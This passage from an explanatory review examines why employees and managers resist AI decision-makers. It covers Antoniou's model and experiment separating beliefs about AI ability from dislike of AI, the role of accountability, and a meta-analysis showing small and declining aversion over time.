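People can also trust an algorithm more than a person and still trust it too little. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, one group received an estimate from a randomly chosen person and the other received an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people. The first group gave the advice an average weight of 24%, and the second gave it 34%. By the researchers' standard, the first group should have given it about 50% and the second close to 100%.

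### Beliefs about ability and dislike of the source

A person might reject AI because they expect worse decisions or because they dislike AI however well it decides. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates these reasons with a model of someone who evaluates work and knows whether a human or an algorithm produced it. The aversion, measured as the gap between their evaluations of human and algorithmic work of the same apparent quality, is

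[τq ÷ (τq + τη)] × (μH − μA) + (cA − cH).

Here μH and μA are the average abilities that the evaluator expects of humans and algorithms, and cH and cA measure how much the evaluator dislikes each source. The evaluator also learns about quality from the work itself. That evidence has precision τη, and the evaluator's prior expectation has precision τq.

Suppose an employee expects a human's report to score 7 out of 10 and an AI's to score 5. If the evidence in the report is as precise as the employee's expectation, the two get equal weight and half of the 2-point gap remains. If the evidence is nine times as precise, the gap shrinks to 0.2 points. But if the employee also dislikes AI by the equivalent of 0.5 points, this adds 0.5 points to the gap however clear the evidence is. Aversion therefore comes from beliefs about ability if it disappears when work is easy to check, and from dislike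 if it remains.

Antoniou tested the model in March 2025 with 349 people in Britain. Each judged whether answers to five economics questions were right or wrong and earned 50 pence for every correct judgment. Some got objective questions with mathematical answers, and others got subjective ones that required judgment under uncertainty. They read that the answers came from economists or from AI chatbots, or learned nothing about the source. The answers were the same regardless of what people were told about the source.

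The participants did not significantly favour the economists' answers on either kind of question. Antoniou gave each person a score from −5 to 5 by subtracting the number of answers marked incorrect from the number marked correct. On the objective questions, the results ruled out an average difference of 1.5 points or more between economists and chatbots. There was also no sign that the economists had a bigger advantage on the subjective questions.

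The experiment found no aversion to chatbots, so it can't show whether beliefs or dislike cause aversion elsewhere. The two could also have cancelled out, for instance if people thought chatbots knew more economics but disliked them. The subjective questions were not value-laden in the usual sense, because each had an answer on which about 70% of academic economists agreed. Participants also had a financial reason to ignore any dislike, since they would lose money by marking a chatbot's correct answer wrong. Employees have no such reason when a survey asks how they feel about having an AI manager.

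Trust may depend on more than expected accuracy. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, most people who were equally confident in the model's forecasts and the human's still chose the human's. In most of the studies, however, the human forecaster was the participant, so participants may have been attached to their own work rather than averse to software. Perceived benevolence does not fit neatly into either half of Antoniou's formula, because doubting that an AI cares is a belief, but not one about its ability to do the task.

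### Someone who can explain and be blamed

A worker who loses a job may want to hear the reasons, dispute them and hold someone responsible if the reasons were wrong. AI can give reasons, but it can't lose a job or reputation over a bad decision. Workers might therefore distrust a decision that no person will answer for, even if it is probably accurate.

This should matter more for some tasks than others. If a shop runs out of milk by noon, everyone can see that the order was too small, and an apology from the buyer would add little. No outcome shows whether a dismissal was fair, so the worker has to judge it by the employer's reasons and response to objections. It may take years to learn whether entering a foreign market was right, and until then staff and investors can only question the executives who chose it.

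Some earlier evidence fits this explanation. The Houston teachers went to court over scores they could not meaningfully check. The EU's platform-work directive and California's SB 947 both give affected workers a person to contact. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants disliked decisions made by an algorithm alone for some reason other than how accurate they expected those decisions to be.

None of this evidence separates the effect of accountability from other influences on trust. The teachers, for example, also disputed how they had been evaluated. To test accountability directly, researchers could give all participants the same AI decision about a bonus and tell half of them that a named manager would explain it and could reverse it. If that half trusted the decision more but did not expect it to be more accurate, accountability would be the likely reason.

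Managers also have to consider who will blame them. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. A manager who overrides a good recommendation may seem to have made an ordinary misjudgment, while one who follows a bad recommendation may have to explain why a computer made the decision. Managers who expect to be judged this way may override a system they trust. In a firm that expects everyone to follow the software, they may follow one they distrust. Override rates therefore partly measure what managers think they can defend.

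### How much aversion there is to explain

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, argue that much of the apparent resistance to AI depends on the context and on how researchers study it. They pooled 440 effect sizes from experiments on 76,142 people over two decades. The average effect was d = −0.21, a small preference for humans. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that would be a gap of about 0.3 points, compared with 2.5 in Lee's performance-evaluation scenario.

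People reacted more negatively to AI in transport and public safety than in areas where it improves productivity, such as business and management. This is moderately encouraging for employers, but the analysis concerns consumers, who can go elsewhere if they dislike a shop's AI. An employee who dislikes an AI manager may have to find another job.

Zehnle and colleagues also found that people reacted most negatively to AI with a physical form, such as robots, but Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable to robots than to algorithms. The two meta-analyses drew on different studies and may have compared robots in different tasks, so these findings are not a good reason to give an AI manager a physical form.

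Effects became smaller as experiments more closely resembled real life. Dong and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Most people in their survey disapproved of AI replacing managers, but online workers were about as motivated under an algorithm as under a researcher. Vignette experiments may therefore exaggerate how strongly employees will object to a system in practice. But aversion can still do harm in real workplaces, as it did among the debt collectors who learned less from feedback labelled as coming from AI.

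Reactions to AI have also become less negative over time, and in the most recent years the average effect was close to zero. Judgments of AI's competence and performance changed most clearly. Some of the change may reflect shifts in what researchers study, but it is also what we would expect if people are noticing that AI is improving, or in Antoniou's terms, if μA has risen towards μH.

People may become more confident in AI's competence without wanting it to decide. In Switzerland, acceptance of AI decisions fell after the release of ChatGPT, and Americans' views on AI hiring recommendations hardly changed in Gallup's surveys. These surveys asked different questions of different people, so they don't contradict Zehnle and colleagues' findings. The results are consistent with people doubting AI's ability less but still wanting personal treatment and a human who is responsible. Researchers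 could test this by asking the same employees each year whether AI would rate their work accurately and whether they would want it to.
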